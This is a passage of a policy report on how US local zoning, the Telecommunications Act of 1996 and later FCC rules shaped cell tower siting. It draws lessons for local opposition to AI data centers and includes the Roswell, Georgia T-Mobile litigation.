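# What cell tower siting fights predict about local opposition to AI data centers

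## Why compare cell towers with AI data centers

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computer servers, built mainly to train and run artificial intelligence models. Like a cell tower, it serves people far beyond the town that hosts it, and in the United States the town usually has a say in whether it gets built. From the mid-1990s, many towns used that say to oppose cell towers. Some companies disguised or moved their towers, and in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 Congress limited towns' power to refuse them.

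Data centers now face the same kind of resistance as cell towers, on a larger scale. Local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion of data center development in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Communities across the country have adopted at least one hundred moratoria (temporary halts on accepting or approving applications), according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. The tower fights are a natural place to look for what happens next because the same local boards apply the same zoning law to both, although the facilities themselves have much less in common.

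### What each facility is, and why it goes where it goes

According to American Tower's *2025 Annual Report*, a typical tower site is a small compound that holds the tower and sometimes one or two equipment shelters. A monopole, a single tubular mast used where space is short or looks matter, is 50 to 200 feet tall and can fit on less than 2,500 square feet of land. Lattice towers, which have three or four legs, are mostly 200 to 400 feet tall. Towers also use little power. *A Parametric Power Model of Multi-Band Sub-6 GHz Cellular Base Stations* (Golard, Agram and colleagues, 2024) combines measurements at working sites with manufacturers' data and estimates that a typical station covering three directions on one frequency band draws 1 to 4 kilowatts. A tower with several bands or carriers draws some multiple of that.

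Cell antennas have to be near the people who use them. A radio signal weakens rapidly with distance from the antenna, according to a fact sheet from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and hills and buildings weaken it further. A carrier with a dead spot in one suburb can move the antennas a short way or mount them on a water tank or rooftop, but it cannot fix the dead spot with antennas in the next state.

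From outside, an AI data center looks like a very large windowless warehouse, or a row of them, with cooling equipment alongside. About half the electricity runs the computers, and cooling typically takes another 40%, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026). The chips sit in cabinets called racks, and one current rack of 72 AI processors uses over 100 kilowatts, based on figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. That rack is a little over two meters tall and uses as much power as at least 25 of the base stations described above.

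The largest AI data center campus now operating, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts of computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is roughly equal to a quarter of a million cell base stations at 4 kilowatts each, and more than the city of San Diego's average of about 800 megawatts. The largest campus on Epoch AI's list of planned sites, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

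Land varies more. From satellite images Epoch AI measured 0.39 square kilometers for the Colossus site in Memphis and 11 for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, enough room for more than 40,000 urban monopole sites. (Press reports put Hyperion higher still, at about 3,650 acres, or nearly 15 square kilometers.)

Electricity supply decides where these campuses go. Most developers want to buy power from the local utility, and Lawson and colleagues report that developers look for areas with spare supply because new power plants and lines typically take several years longer to build than a data center. Distance from users hardly matters for most AI work. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. As a result, development is already shifting toward rural areas. Wiseman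 (2026), writing for Penn State's Center for Energy Law and Policy, cites a Pew Research Center analysis that found 87% of existing data centers in urban areas and 67% of planned ones in rural areas.

### How a project gets permission

Siting means deciding where a facility may go and on what conditions. Congress left land use to the states, which gave municipalities the power to zone (Ostrow 2011, *Process Preemption in Federal Siting Regimes*). Zoning is the local law that divides land into districts and sets the uses allowed in each. A proposal can then take one of three routes, which Lovelady's *Types of Development Decisions* describes for North Carolina. Names and details differ in other states.

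If the zoning already allows the use, the project can proceed by right, which means a staff planner must issue the permit if the project meets objective standards. Nobody has to notify the neighbors or hold a hearing, on the theory that the public had its hearing when the locality adopted the ordinance.

Other uses need a special use permit, which many places call a conditional use permit. A board holds a hearing much like a trial, with witnesses testifying under oath. It applies standards that call for judgment, such as whether the project is in harmony with the area or will harm nearby property values. Neighbors can find this frustrating, because a large turnout has little effect without evidence. If the applicant makes its case and opponents answer only with general fears, the board must approve the permit. A court hearing an appeal reviews whether the board followed the procedure and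 had enough evidence, but does not rehear the case.

Where the zoning does not allow the use, the developer must ask the elected governing board to rezone the land. The locality publishes notice and mails it to neighbors, the planning board makes a recommendation, and anyone may speak at the hearing. The governing board's decision is political, and it can refuse on any reasonable ground related to land use. It can also agree on conditions for that one site. Courts defer heavily to the board's decision, whether it approves or refuses the rezoning.

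So residents' influence depends heavily on whether a project is approved by right or needs a discretionary permit, and zoning text written years earlier usually determines which. Gordon (2026), in *Data centers are here, and more are coming*, reports that most local governments have treated data centers as an industrial use and that relatively few codes regulate them explicitly. In many places data centers are therefore approved by right, which leaves the local government unable to attach conditions, according to AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits*. Some codes apply different rules by size. Fairfax County, Virginia, allows data centers by right in most industrial districts up to 80,000 square feet of floor area and requires a discretionary permit above that, according to the American Planning Association's *Managing AI Build-Out in a Winner-Take-Most World*.

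A dispute in Chatham County, North Carolina, has most of these elements. The site has been zoned for heavy industry since 2018, when officials were promoting the area for large-scale manufacturing and technology. According to the developer's court papers, the county confirmed in October 2025 that a 750-megawatt data center there was a "use permitted by right" once water and sewer service arrived. The plan includes cryptocurrency mining as well as conventional data center work. On February 11, 2026, after residents had organized against AI data centers, the county adopted a 12-month moratorium and stopped processing the site plan. The developer, which says it has spent more than $11 million, sued that spring to have the moratorium struck down or its project exempted, as North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) reported. If the developer is right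 about the permit, neighbors would have had to object in 2018, before the data center was proposed.

A moratorium is the usual way for a locality to reopen a question that its own code had settled. According to Columbia Law School, courts and statutes generally require a finding that the locality needs the time to study effects or rewrite its rules, a fixed end date (often no more than a year), nondiscriminatory scope and a valid public purpose. Some states grant the power by statute. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court refused in 2001 to infer it from the general power to zone. A moratorium normally isn't retroactive. The one Charlotte adopted in June 2026 lets approved projects proceed, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

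### Three outcomes

Many siting disputes end when the board approves the project with conditions or the company gives up. The tower fights also produced three less common outcomes, which are the ones to look for in data center disputes.

*Camouflage* means making a facility hard to notice or identify. A company can do this by disguising the structure, as with some cell towers, or by keeping secret who is building it and why.

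*Relocation* means moving the project to another place or jurisdiction, or onto land that local government does not control.

*Preemption* means that a higher level of government overrides the law or decision of a lower one. It comes in two forms. In the first, which Ostrow named process preemption, Congress constrains how local governments make siting decisions but leaves the decisions with them. The 1996 Act is an example. It generally preserves local zoning over towers but forbids, among other things, a blanket prohibition, according to MTAS's *Federal Laws Affecting Tower Placement*, a guide for Tennessee municipalities. The second form, full preemption, takes the siting decision away from local government. For example, since 2005 the Natural Gas Act has given a federal commission "exclusive authority" to approve or deny liquefied natural gas terminals, as the First Circuit noted in *Weaver's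 Cove Energy, LLC v. Rhode Island Coastal Resources* (2009).

States can also preempt local rules, as West Virginia did fully in 2025 with a law that bars local ordinances from limiting certified "high impact" data centers "in any way". de Boer (2026), in *State Intervention in Local Zoning*, argues for a lighter version, in which states use procedural mandates and objective standards to constrain local zoning without replacing it. The three outcomes can also combine. A company might withhold its name in one county, lose there anyway, and move to a county in a state that has preempted local limits.

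### Seeing and deciding

Public visibility and democratic control are themes throughout this report. Public visibility is whether residents can learn that a facility exists, who runs it, what it consumes and what it is for. Democratic control is whether the people affected can refuse the facility or set conditions on it, through officials, courts or votes. The two are easy to confuse because people can hardly oppose a project they don't know about.

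Suppose a company builds a data center on land where zoning allows one by right. It puts its name on the gate, publishes its monthly power and water use, and gives tours. Everyone in town knows what the place is, but nobody there had the power to refuse it. In the next town, a developer with an unfamiliar name asks the council to rezone a farm for a "technology campus". The council has full discretion, so it could vote no or demand a quieter cooling system. But its members don't know that the tenant will be an AI company, or that the site will use more electricity than the rest of the county. The first town has high visibility and low control, while the second has high control and low visibility.

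A large AI data center is hard to hide because its cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. Epoch AI uses these images to estimate computing capacity, and its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. But Epoch AI says outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the computers inside.

### What one precedent can show

Companies disguised or moved cell towers many times, in different towns under different boards, so those cases give us some evidence of what companies tend to do when neighbors object. Congress limited local governments' power to refuse towers only once. That proves Congress can respond to local resistance this way, and the law's history may show why it did, but a single case can't show how often Congress would do the same in a similar position.

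The choice of precedent also affects the prediction. Congress has moved siting authority toward the federal government for railroads, gas pipelines and wireless service, and left the siting of power plants largely to the states. For wind and solar farms, which have also drawn fierce local opposition, *Community Influence in Streamlined Siting Regimes* (Outka and Stokes, 2026) describes local control as a dominant model, with several states shifting authority between the local and state levels. Someone who started from wind farms would expect the main fights over data centers to take place in state legislatures, while someone who started from gas terminals might expect full federal preemption. Cell towers have advantages as a starting point because private companies built them, zoning boards ruled on them and the record covers three decades, but they are one case among several.

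An outcome of cell tower siting fights should carry over to data centers to the extent that its causes are also present there. Different outcomes have different causes.

Disguising a cell tower addresses objections to its appearance. The tactic should carry over to data centers if neighbors mainly object to how they look and developers can afford to hide them. Keeping the builder's identity secret helps a developer when residents who find out late have fewer ways to object, which depends on the permit route and on what the law requires an applicant to disclose.

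A company can relocate a project only if another site meets its technical needs about as well and the local government there is more willing to approve the project or has less power to refuse it.

Preemption has the most demanding requirements. Local refusals have to add up to an obstacle that Congress regards as national. Enough people have to want the service, or enough lawmakers have to believe the country needs it, to outweigh the objectors. There also has to be a workable test for when a locality has gone too far. For towers, the test that mattered most was "effective prohibition", meaning local regulation that in effect prohibits wireless service without banning it outright.

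If one of these conditions fails, the outcome might still happen for another reason, but we couldn't predict it from cell towers. The difference in scale affects every condition. A remedy that worked for a mast drawing a few kilowatts on a plot smaller than a tennis court would also have to work for a data center that uses more power than San Diego.

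## The Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the limits on refusing a tower

Congress limited towns' power to refuse cell towers at a time when carriers needed many more of them. The FCC had begun auctioning radio spectrum for digital mobile phone service, and one auction that closed in March 1995 raised about $7 billion. The licenses came with construction deadlines, and winners of the largest licenses had to offer service to a third of the people in their territory within five years. The new service also used higher frequencies than the older cellular networks, so its signals did not reach as far and each company needed its antennas closer together. Trade forecasts of additional antenna sites ran as high as about 100,000.

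Most of those sites needed a local permit, and many zoning codes had no rules for them, much as many codes today have none for data centers. Some boards refused applications, and others adopted moratoria while they wrote rules. Medina, Washington, a wealthy suburb of Seattle, adopted a six-month moratorium on February 13, 1996, five days after President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act. Sprint, which wanted to build there, sued and lost. The judge upheld the moratorium because it was short and the city kept processing applications while it lasted.

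*The Siting of Wireless Communications Facilities* (Ruane, 2012), a legal overview for members of Congress, reports that local boards and community groups mostly fought towers in residential neighborhoods and scenic areas. Many people feared that radio waves from the antennas would make them ill. Others thought the towers were ugly or expected them to lower the value of their homes. Neighbors also resented learning about a tower from a hearing notice after a company had leased a small plot from one landowner, often a farmer or a church.

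### How Congress reached a compromise

The carriers went first to the FCC, where their trade association, CTIA, asked the agency in December 1994 to adopt a rule preempting local zoning of towers. Congress was rewriting telecommunications law at the same time, and the House took up the carriers' complaint. The House Commerce Committee's *Communications Act of 1995* (1995), its report on the House bill, described local siting rules as an inconsistent patchwork that would slow the new networks. The bill would have had the FCC set a national siting policy after a committee of local governments, public safety agencies and companies had tried to draft one. The Senate's bill did not address siting.

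The two sides then met in the conference committee, which reconciles House and Senate bills. Its members included Scott Klug of Wisconsin, who had co-sponsored the antenna siting amendment, and Bob Goodlatte of Virginia, who had been defending local zoning on behalf of cities, states and counties, as Gregson (1995) reported in the trade publication RCR Wireless. Both were Republicans, so the split did not follow party lines. Thomas Bliley, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, had already described a middle position on the House floor that August, saying that a town could decide where a pole went but could not refuse every pole.

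The committee finished on January 31, 1996, with a text close to Bliley's description. Its report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Telecommunications Act of 1996* (1996), explains that the negotiators dropped the national siting policy and left decisions to state and local governments, with a few limits. They also wrote that the FCC should end its proceeding on preempting local zoning. Both chambers passed the bill the next day by very large margins.

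The carriers asked for full preemption but got only process preemption. Part of the reason was probably political, since the Republican majority elected in 1994 had promised to return power to states and localities, and local governments lobbied hard. The compromise also fits the rest of communications law, which, as *Stepping In* (Linebaugh, 2021) explains, sets up a dual system of federal and state regulation and does not fully displace state law. Practicality must have mattered too. A federal agency can rule on a few dozen gas terminals, but it would have struggled to hold hearings on 100,000 antenna sites. That obstacle would be much smaller for AI campuses, because there are so few of them.

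### What the Act requires, clause by clause

The siting rules are in section 704 of the Act, which lawyers usually cite as 47 U.S.C. 332(c)(7). The section, titled "Preservation of local zoning authority", opens with a general rule that, apart from the limits that follow, nothing in federal communications law affects local authority over where companies place, build or modify wireless facilities (City of Albany, *Federal Telecommunications Act of 1996*). *Regulation of Wireless Communications Facilities Siting*, a chapter written for local officials, reports that applicants nonetheless often tell them they "must" approve a tower because federal law requires it.

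A local government may not unreasonably discriminate among companies that provide equivalent services. This clause protects new competitors from boards that favor the carrier already in town. Boards can still treat towers differently if the towers differ in looks or safety. For example, according to the negotiators' report, a town that approves a tower in a commercial district does not have to approve a competitor's 50-foot tower in a residential one.

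*No effective prohibition.* Local rules may not prohibit wireless service, either outright or in effect. Ruane describes two less obvious forms of prohibition that the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, identified in 2002. A town might write rules that no tower could meet, or it might reject the only feasible site for filling a significant gap in a carrier's coverage. The same court had earlier required carriers to show that further reasonable efforts were so likely to fail that trying would be a waste of time, though other courts have required less.

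The Act requires local governments to decide on tower applications within a reasonable time but doesn't set a number of days. According to the negotiators' report, a reasonable time meant the usual period for that kind of zoning decision, and carriers were not to get preferential treatment. The FCC later moved far from that interpretation.

A board that refuses a tower must do so in writing and support the refusal with substantial evidence in a written record. The phrase "substantial evidence" comes from the law on court review of government agencies. It means a judge decides only whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate, not whether the board was right. The Act doesn't list acceptable reasons for refusal, which come from the town's own zoning code.

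If a facility complies with the FCC's limits on radio emissions, a local government may not regulate its placement because of the emissions' environmental effects, which courts interpret to include health effects.

A carrier whose application is denied or left unanswered has 30 days to sue and can go straight to federal court. The court must expedite the case. If the carrier wins, the judge usually orders the town to issue the permit. The Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that carriers cannot also collect damages under the federal civil rights statute, which limits what a town risks by saying no.

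These limits mostly govern how a board decides. Pestle's article for planners, *Federal Cell Tower Zoning* (2011), concludes that the Act leaves most of the substance of zoning law alone and that carriers have won most often on the procedural requirements. Some local vetoes are not subject to these limits. Huntington Beach, California, requires a public vote before certain construction on city parkland, and T-Mobile's subsidiary Omnipoint wanted to put antennas in two parks. Kelley Drye's *Courts Continue to Strictly Interpret the Preemptive Scope of Tower Siting Rules* (2013) reported that the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that year that the Act's limits did not apply to the voting requirement.

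### Which reasons for refusal survive

At a hypothetical hearing in the town of Alder Falls, a carrier asks to build a 140-foot monopole behind a church. It presents a map of a dead spot along the state road and an engineer's statement that emissions will be far below the federal limit. The zoning code lets the board refuse a special use permit if a structure would harm scenic views or nearby property values.

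A local board cannot reject a tower because of studies on cancer and radio waves that a resident submits, even if every member finds them convincing. The Act's emissions clause bars local governments from refusing a tower over the effects of its radio emissions if the tower meets the FCC's limits.

A real estate agent then presents sales records showing that houses near a tower in the next town sold for less than similar houses farther away. The records are specific evidence on a standard in the code, and federal courts have upheld refusals that rested on property values. She should not add that the buyers were afraid of radiation, because the carrier will then argue that the board is regulating emissions indirectly, and a federal court in California accepted that argument in 2003.

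The strongest evidence comes from a retired surveyor, who floated a balloon to 140 feet above the church and photographed it from the lakeside overlook that the town advertises to visitors. Courts have repeatedly accepted this kind of evidence. Ruane cites a Wisconsin county that could refuse a tower because it would mar an especially scenic stretch of land, and an Eighth Circuit case in which the tower would have blocked the view from a nearby home's window.

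When a carrier proposed a tower disguised as a flagpole in Mequon, Wisconsin, a few residents told the city they just didn't like poles, then admitted they had no objection to flagpoles. The Seventh Circuit ruled for the carrier in 2003 because a blanket dislike of poles is not substantial evidence.

A resident may argue that the town doesn't need another tower because her own carrier's service is fine. Courts used to disagree about whether this was a valid reason to refuse one. The Fourth Circuit read the Act to bar towns only from prohibiting all wireless service, so one working carrier was enough to comply, while the First Circuit thought each carrier had its own claim. In 2009 the FCC sided with the First Circuit, so a town now breaks the law if it refuses a tower solely because another carrier already serves the area.

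The weight of the last item, a petition with 600 signatures, depends on where Alder Falls is. In 1998 the Fourth Circuit upheld the Virginia Beach city council's refusal of two 135-foot towers, which was based largely on residents' opposition. The judges reasoned that carriers will always bring experts and exhibits, and that if such evidence always decided the case, the Act would always override public opinion. Other courts look for evidence that supports the residents' objections, especially when the decision is made by a board that must apply set standards rather than by an elected council.

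If the board votes no and sends the carrier a letter citing the balloon photographs and the code's standard on scenic views, the refusal probably has substantial evidence behind it. The carrier can still win if it shows that the church is the only workable site. T-Mobile won this way in Anacortes, Washington, in 2009. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the city had enough evidence to refuse under its own code, but ruled for T-Mobile because the proposal was the least intrusive way to fill a significant gap in coverage and the city had not shown that any other site would work.

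A board that acts carelessly is much less likely to win in court. If it puts nothing in writing, or refuses one carrier after approving a rival's identical tower next door, a judge may order the permit without considering the tower's effect on the view.

### What the emissions clause did to hearings

Under this clause, boards could no longer act on the fear of radiation that brought many residents to the hearing. Residents could still talk about it, but the board's lawyer would normally advise members to disregard it, and local planning offices said in advance that boards could not consider it. *Wireless Towers*, a handout from Knox Planning in Tennessee, explains that the FCC alone is responsible for decisions about radiation from towers and that local agencies have no authority to decide on that basis.

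The Act bars local governments from refusing a tower because of its radio emissions if those emissions meet federal limits. Residents who were worried about cancer did better to talk about views and house prices, and local organizers learned to coach their neighbors to do so. The official record of a tower fight can therefore be a poor guide to why people opposed the tower. Boards also had a reason to discourage talk about health, because a carrier could use it in court to argue that the board's stated reasons were a pretext. In 2014 the Fourth Circuit held that Loudoun County, Virginia, had violated the Act when its board gave emissions as one reason for a refusal, even though the board also had lawful reasons.

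There is a good argument for the clause. Malcolm Tuesley, in a law journal article that Ruane quotes, wrote that its purpose was to keep siting decisions from resting on "unscientific or irrational fears". Exposure on the ground near a tower is normally a small fraction of the federal limit. The health objection also applies equally to every tower. A carrier can address a complaint about a view by moving or shortening the tower, but moving it doesn't address the objection that radio waves are dangerous. If boards could refuse on that ground, any town could refuse every tower, which Congress had decided not to allow.

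Residents lost their local say over radio emissions, and Congress gave them no comparable place to raise the issue. The FCC sets its exposure limits in national proceedings that few residents hear about. It adopted the current limits in 1996, and the Second Circuit upheld them in 2000. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FCC had not adequately explained its decision to keep them and sent the question back to the agency, but it did not suspend the limits. A town worried by that ruling still could not refuse a tower because of it. Tower hearings stayed public and well attended, but residents had no control over the issue many of them cared about most.

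### Deadlines, automatic approvals and small cells

The Act required towns to act on applications within a "reasonable period of time," but some were still slow. In July 2008, CTIA went back to the FCC to complain of delays, some longer than two years. In November 2009, the agency set deadlines of 90 days for collocation, which means adding antennas to an existing structure, and 150 days for other applications, including new towers. These deadlines became known as shot clocks. The FCC refused CTIA's request to treat applications as approved when time ran out, so a carrier still had to sue, and the town could argue in court that its delay was reasonable.

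Arlington, Texas, Los Angeles, San Antonio and other local governments argued before the Supreme Court that the FCC had no authority to set deadlines, because Congress had left disputes over these clauses to the courts and given the FCC a role only on emissions. What the negotiators wrote in 1996 about usual periods and no preferential treatment gave them some support. The Court ruled against them in 2013, six to three, holding that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even on how far the agency's own power extends. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, and in 2024 he wrote the opinion in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which ended that kind of deference. The older rulings still stand, but the FCC will have to defend any new reading of the 1996 Act without the deference it received in *City of Arlington*.

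Congress went further in 2012. Section 6409 of a tax and spending law, known in the industry as the Spectrum Act, requires local governments to approve modifications to an existing tower or base station that do not "substantially change the physical dimensions" of the structure. Aesthetics, property values and neighbors' testimony are not grounds for refusal. For these requests, Congress moved from process preemption to nearly full preemption, since the town processes the application but cannot deny it.

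Congress had not defined a "substantial" change, so the FCC did in 2014. Away from public streets, an operator can generally add about 20 feet to a tower, or 10 percent if that is more, without the change counting as substantial. The FCC also gave towns 60 days to act and made approval automatic if they missed the deadline, which it had refused to do in 2009. Suppose the board in Alder Falls had bargained the carrier down from 140 feet to 100. The owner could later raise the tower to about 120, and the board would have to approve it. A board that knows this has less reason to compromise. Towns kept some protection against changes that would defeat a tower's disguise, and the Ninth Circuit has read that exception broadly. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that favors stronger federal limits, disapproves of that reading.

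The next disputes were over small cells, antennas of a few cubic feet that carriers wanted to mount by the thousand on streetlights and utility poles for 5G service. In 2018 the FCC limited local governments' fees for small cells to roughly the governments' costs, and it set deadlines for deciding applications of 60 days on existing structures and 90 days on new ones. It also adopted a broader view of effective prohibition, under which a local rule is unlawful if it materially inhibits a carrier from improving its service, even where there is no gap in coverage. In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld the fee limits and the deadlines but struck down requirements that local rules on appearance be objective and no stricter than those for other utility equipment.

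A companion order from 2018 matters more for data centers because it concerned moratoria, which communities now use against them. In it the FCC declared that moratoria on telecommunications facilities are generally unlawful, and the *City of Portland* court upheld that as well (FCC, 2026). Earlier, the court in the Medina case had accepted a short moratorium, and a 1998 agreement between local governments and the industry had treated moratoria of up to 180 days as tolerable. The FCC could rule against moratoria because the 1996 Act separately bans local barriers to telecommunications service. Congress has passed nothing comparable for data centers.

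### Where the current proposals stand

Both the FCC and Congress have recently tried to tighten the limits again, and as of early December 2026 neither has finished.

The FCC opened docket 25-276 in September 2025. In its formal proposal, *Build America* (2025), the agency asks for comment on how to free towers from what it calls unlawful regulatory burdens. According to a law firm's summary, TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted NPRM Proposing Reforms* (2025), the questions cover whether local rules hold back large towers, cause unreasonable delay, impose excessive fees or make approval depend on appearance. The agency is also considering a fast process for permit disputes, which it calls a "rocket docket".

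The FCC is asking whether to shorten its deadlines, apply its 2018 approach to large towers, and count an application as approved when a locality misses its deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* (2026). The last change would matter most, because a town that missed the deadline on a new 150-foot tower could no longer reject it, and neighbors would have to sue to stop it.

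Carriers welcomed the proposal. State and local governments disputed that their rules delay networks at all, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Wireless Industry Wants FCC to Cap Local Permitting Fees, Impose Shot Clocks* (2025). They also asked for 15 more days to reply to the industry's comments, but the FCC (2026) denied the request. The agency's published agenda listed November 2, 2026, as the effective date for final rules, but trade coverage through early December mentions no final order.

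In a related change, the FCC voted on September 30, 2026, to roll back its environmental reviews of wireless projects, as Neenan (2026) reported in *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*. Most new sites that don't have to register with the agency will not need federal environmental review from December 17, according to the investment writer Gayed (2026) in *The FCC Just Erased Environmental Review for Most New Cell Sites*. Tall towers that do have to register will still be reviewed, but the order drops the requirement to notify the local public, so nearby residents lose one way of finding out about a tower. Part of the new procedure is waiting for a separate paperwork review. The order doesn't change local zoning or the limits on radio exposure.

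H.R. 2289, the American Broadband Deployment Act, began in Congress as a one-page bill on environmental and historic review. It grew in committee to about 100 pages with more than 20 permitting provisions, according to *US House Committee Advances Sweeping Broadband Bill, Gutting Local Land-Use Authority* (2026) on Conduit Street, a blog of Maryland's county governments. The U.S. House of Representatives' committee report, *American Broadband Deployment Act of 2025* (2026), shows that the bill's first section kept the 1996 title, "Preservation of local zoning authority", but local governments did not think the bill preserved that authority. The bill would write deadlines into the statute, including 60 or 90 days for small wireless facilities, and treat a request as granted when a deadline passes. It would also cap fees at a locality's actual and direct costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's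 *Rep. Buddy Carter Brings Stalled Shot Clock Bill* (2026).

The bill passed committee 26 to 24 in December 2025. House leaders planned a floor vote for April 2026 but canceled it. The national associations of cities, counties and mayors all opposed the bill, according to NSDA's *April 21, 2026 American Broadband Deployment Update* (2026), a notice from an association of special-purpose local governments. *Carter Continues to Back His Permitting Bill* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the sponsor, Buddy Carter of Georgia, said on December 1 that the bill would not pass in this Congress, which had about ten working days left. Carter gave up his House seat to run for the Senate and lost the primary, so someone else would have to reintroduce the bill in January.

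On the same day, the House sent President Trump a much larger permitting package that the Senate had already passed, according to *House Passes Permitting Package* (Neenan, 2026). The package's broadband provision only exempts some federally funded wired projects from environmental review, and summaries of the package describe no local deadlines or fee caps. Congress was willing to cut federal reviews but left local ones unchanged. This is a useful sign of how Congress might treat data centers. After local officials from both parties objected, a House with a Republican majority did not vote on a bill that mostly concerned antennas, poles and cables.

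The FCC has had more success because it can act without a new vote in Congress, as long as the courts accept its reading of the 1996 Act. It is using the same approach for wired networks. According to Law360's *FCC Considering 120-Day Deadline For Permit Approvals*, it planned to propose that a locality that takes longer than four months to decide on a permit be presumed to have prohibited service. No federal agency has a similar statute to interpret for data centers.

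### How much of the buildout the Act explains

By CTIA's count, the United States had just under 20,000 cell sites in mid-1995 and just over 250,000 in mid-2010. A site is one carrier's installation at one location, so a rooftop antenna counts as one site and a tower with three carriers counts as three. People often cite these figures as tower counts, but there were a good deal fewer towers than sites, although the number of towers also grew a lot.

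The Act took effect just as the number of sites began to climb, but carriers would have needed many more sites under any zoning law because demand was climbing too. CTIA counted about 28 million subscribers in mid-1995 and about 293 million in mid-2010, so subscribers multiplied by a little over ten while sites multiplied by a little under thirteen. Call minutes grew much faster than either, from under 40 billion a year to more than 2 trillion, and by 2010 people were also using their phones for the internet.

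Growth before the Act supports the same conclusion. CTIA counted fewer than 5,000 sites in mid-1990, and the number roughly quadrupled over the next five years, when federal law put no limits on local zoning of towers. In the five years after that, with the Act in force for most of them, it grew nearly fivefold, to about 96,000. But the second period also had new digital licenses, which came with construction deadlines and brought several new competitors to each city, so there is little difference left for the Act to explain.

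The later rules account for even less of the total. CTIA already counted about 220,000 sites in 2008, when it complained about delays. Carriers had built nearly nine-tenths of the 2010 network before the FCC set any deadline, and all of it before the Spectrum Act.

These totals don't rule out an effect. Nobody can observe how many boards would have refused towers without the Act, and court reports don't include boards that approved a tower because their lawyer warned of a lawsuit. Even a few refusals can matter, because gaps in coverage make a phone network less useful to everyone who drives through them. Demand probably determined how many sites carriers built, while the Act made a difference mainly in the places that resisted. Most towns would have accepted towers in some form because their own residents wanted to use their phones. A carrier with a real gap in its coverage could now ask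 a federal judge to order the permit if a town held out.

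## Roswell, Georgia: sixteen years over one tower

Roswell, Georgia, a well-off suburb north of Atlanta, has resisted one cell tower since 2010. T-Mobile sued when the city refused its application, and the dispute has reached the Supreme Court once and produced two major rulings from a federal appeals court. In May 2026 the appeals court threw out T-Mobile's most recent win and rejected the test that most federal courts use to decide when a refusal amounts to effective prohibition.

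### A pine tree taller than the pines

T-Mobile first wanted to put its antennas on the roof of a fire station, according to *T-Mobile South, LLC v. City of Roswell, Georgia* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2023). The city said no, so the company picked 2.8 vacant acres beside a lake, in a neighborhood of single-family houses. On February 2, 2010, it applied to build a 108-foot tower there disguised as a pine tree, which the industry calls a monopine. Roswell's ordinance required the disguise, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2015). But the real trees on the lot were 83 to 86 feet tall, so the tower would have stood more than 20 feet above them.

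The city's zoning staff found that the application met the ordinance and recommended approval with conditions, according to Iowa State University Extension's *T-Mobile South case argued before US Supreme Court* (2014). Neighbors gathered more than 900 signatures on a petition that called the tower out of character with the area. In its complaint, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix*, T-Mobile counted 19 antenna sites in the city, 16 of them on existing towers or other structures instead of new ones.

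The council held a two-hour hearing on April 12. Four members voiced concerns, and all six voted to refuse. Two days later the city sent T-Mobile a letter that announced the refusal and gave no reasons. T-Mobile sued in May.

Roswell's lawyers, Carothers and Reid, later argued to the Supreme Court in *Response in Opposition to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that such fights were reaching residential streets because carriers had taken the commercial and industrial sites in the 1990s and now wanted to put towers among houses. They also argued that carriers could fill gaps with small antennas on poles and buildings, and thought tall towers might be "dinosaurs" within a decade. Their explanation for the fights is plausible, but their prediction about tall towers has not held up. Twelve years later, T-Mobile was still in court over the same tower, and the FCC was considering new rules to speed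 up others like it.

### Five years over a letter

The first stage of the lawsuit was about whether the city's letter was an adequate written denial. In March 2012 the trial judge, Amy Totenberg, ruled that it was not, because it did not explain the city's reasons, and ordered the city to grant the permit. She did not consider whether the reasons were good. T-Mobile agreed not to build while the city appealed, and in 2013 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, sided with the city.

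The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *T-Mobile South, LLC v. City of Roswell* in January 2015. Justice Sotomayor wrote that a town must give its reasons in writing, although they can appear in any written record, including the minutes of a meeting. The town must also release them at essentially the same time as the refusal, so that a carrier knows the reasons before its 30 days to sue run out. Roswell's minutes were detailed enough, but the city published them 26 days after its refusal letter.

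Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, objected that the Act contained no such deadline and that T-Mobile had not been harmed. The company had attended the hearing and often brought its own court reporter to such meetings. He expected the ruling to matter little, since a town could delay its final decision until the minutes were typed, but thought it might be "a trap for the unwary hamlet or two." Local governments saw the ruling as a win on balance, as the title of ICMA's *local governments mostly win cell tower supreme court case* reflects. T-Mobile had wanted towns to issue a formal decision with reasons, but the Court accepted minutes.

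### The significant gap test

The case returned to Totenberg, who ruled in October 2016 that the city did have substantial evidence for its refusal, since the tower would have harmed the view and might have lowered property values. As in Anacortes, that finding was not enough to uphold the refusal, because the ban on effective prohibition is a separate limit.

The Act does not define "effect of prohibiting", so courts, starting with the Second Circuit in 1999, developed the significant gap test. A carrier must show that its coverage has a significant gap and that its proposed tower is the least intrusive way to close it. "Intrusive" refers to harm to whatever the town was trying to protect, which in Roswell meant the look of the neighborhood and the value of its houses. T-Mobile therefore had to show that it had looked for other sites and that none of them would close the gap with less harm.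 The Seventh Circuit, like the First, is stricter and requires proof that no workable alternative exists.

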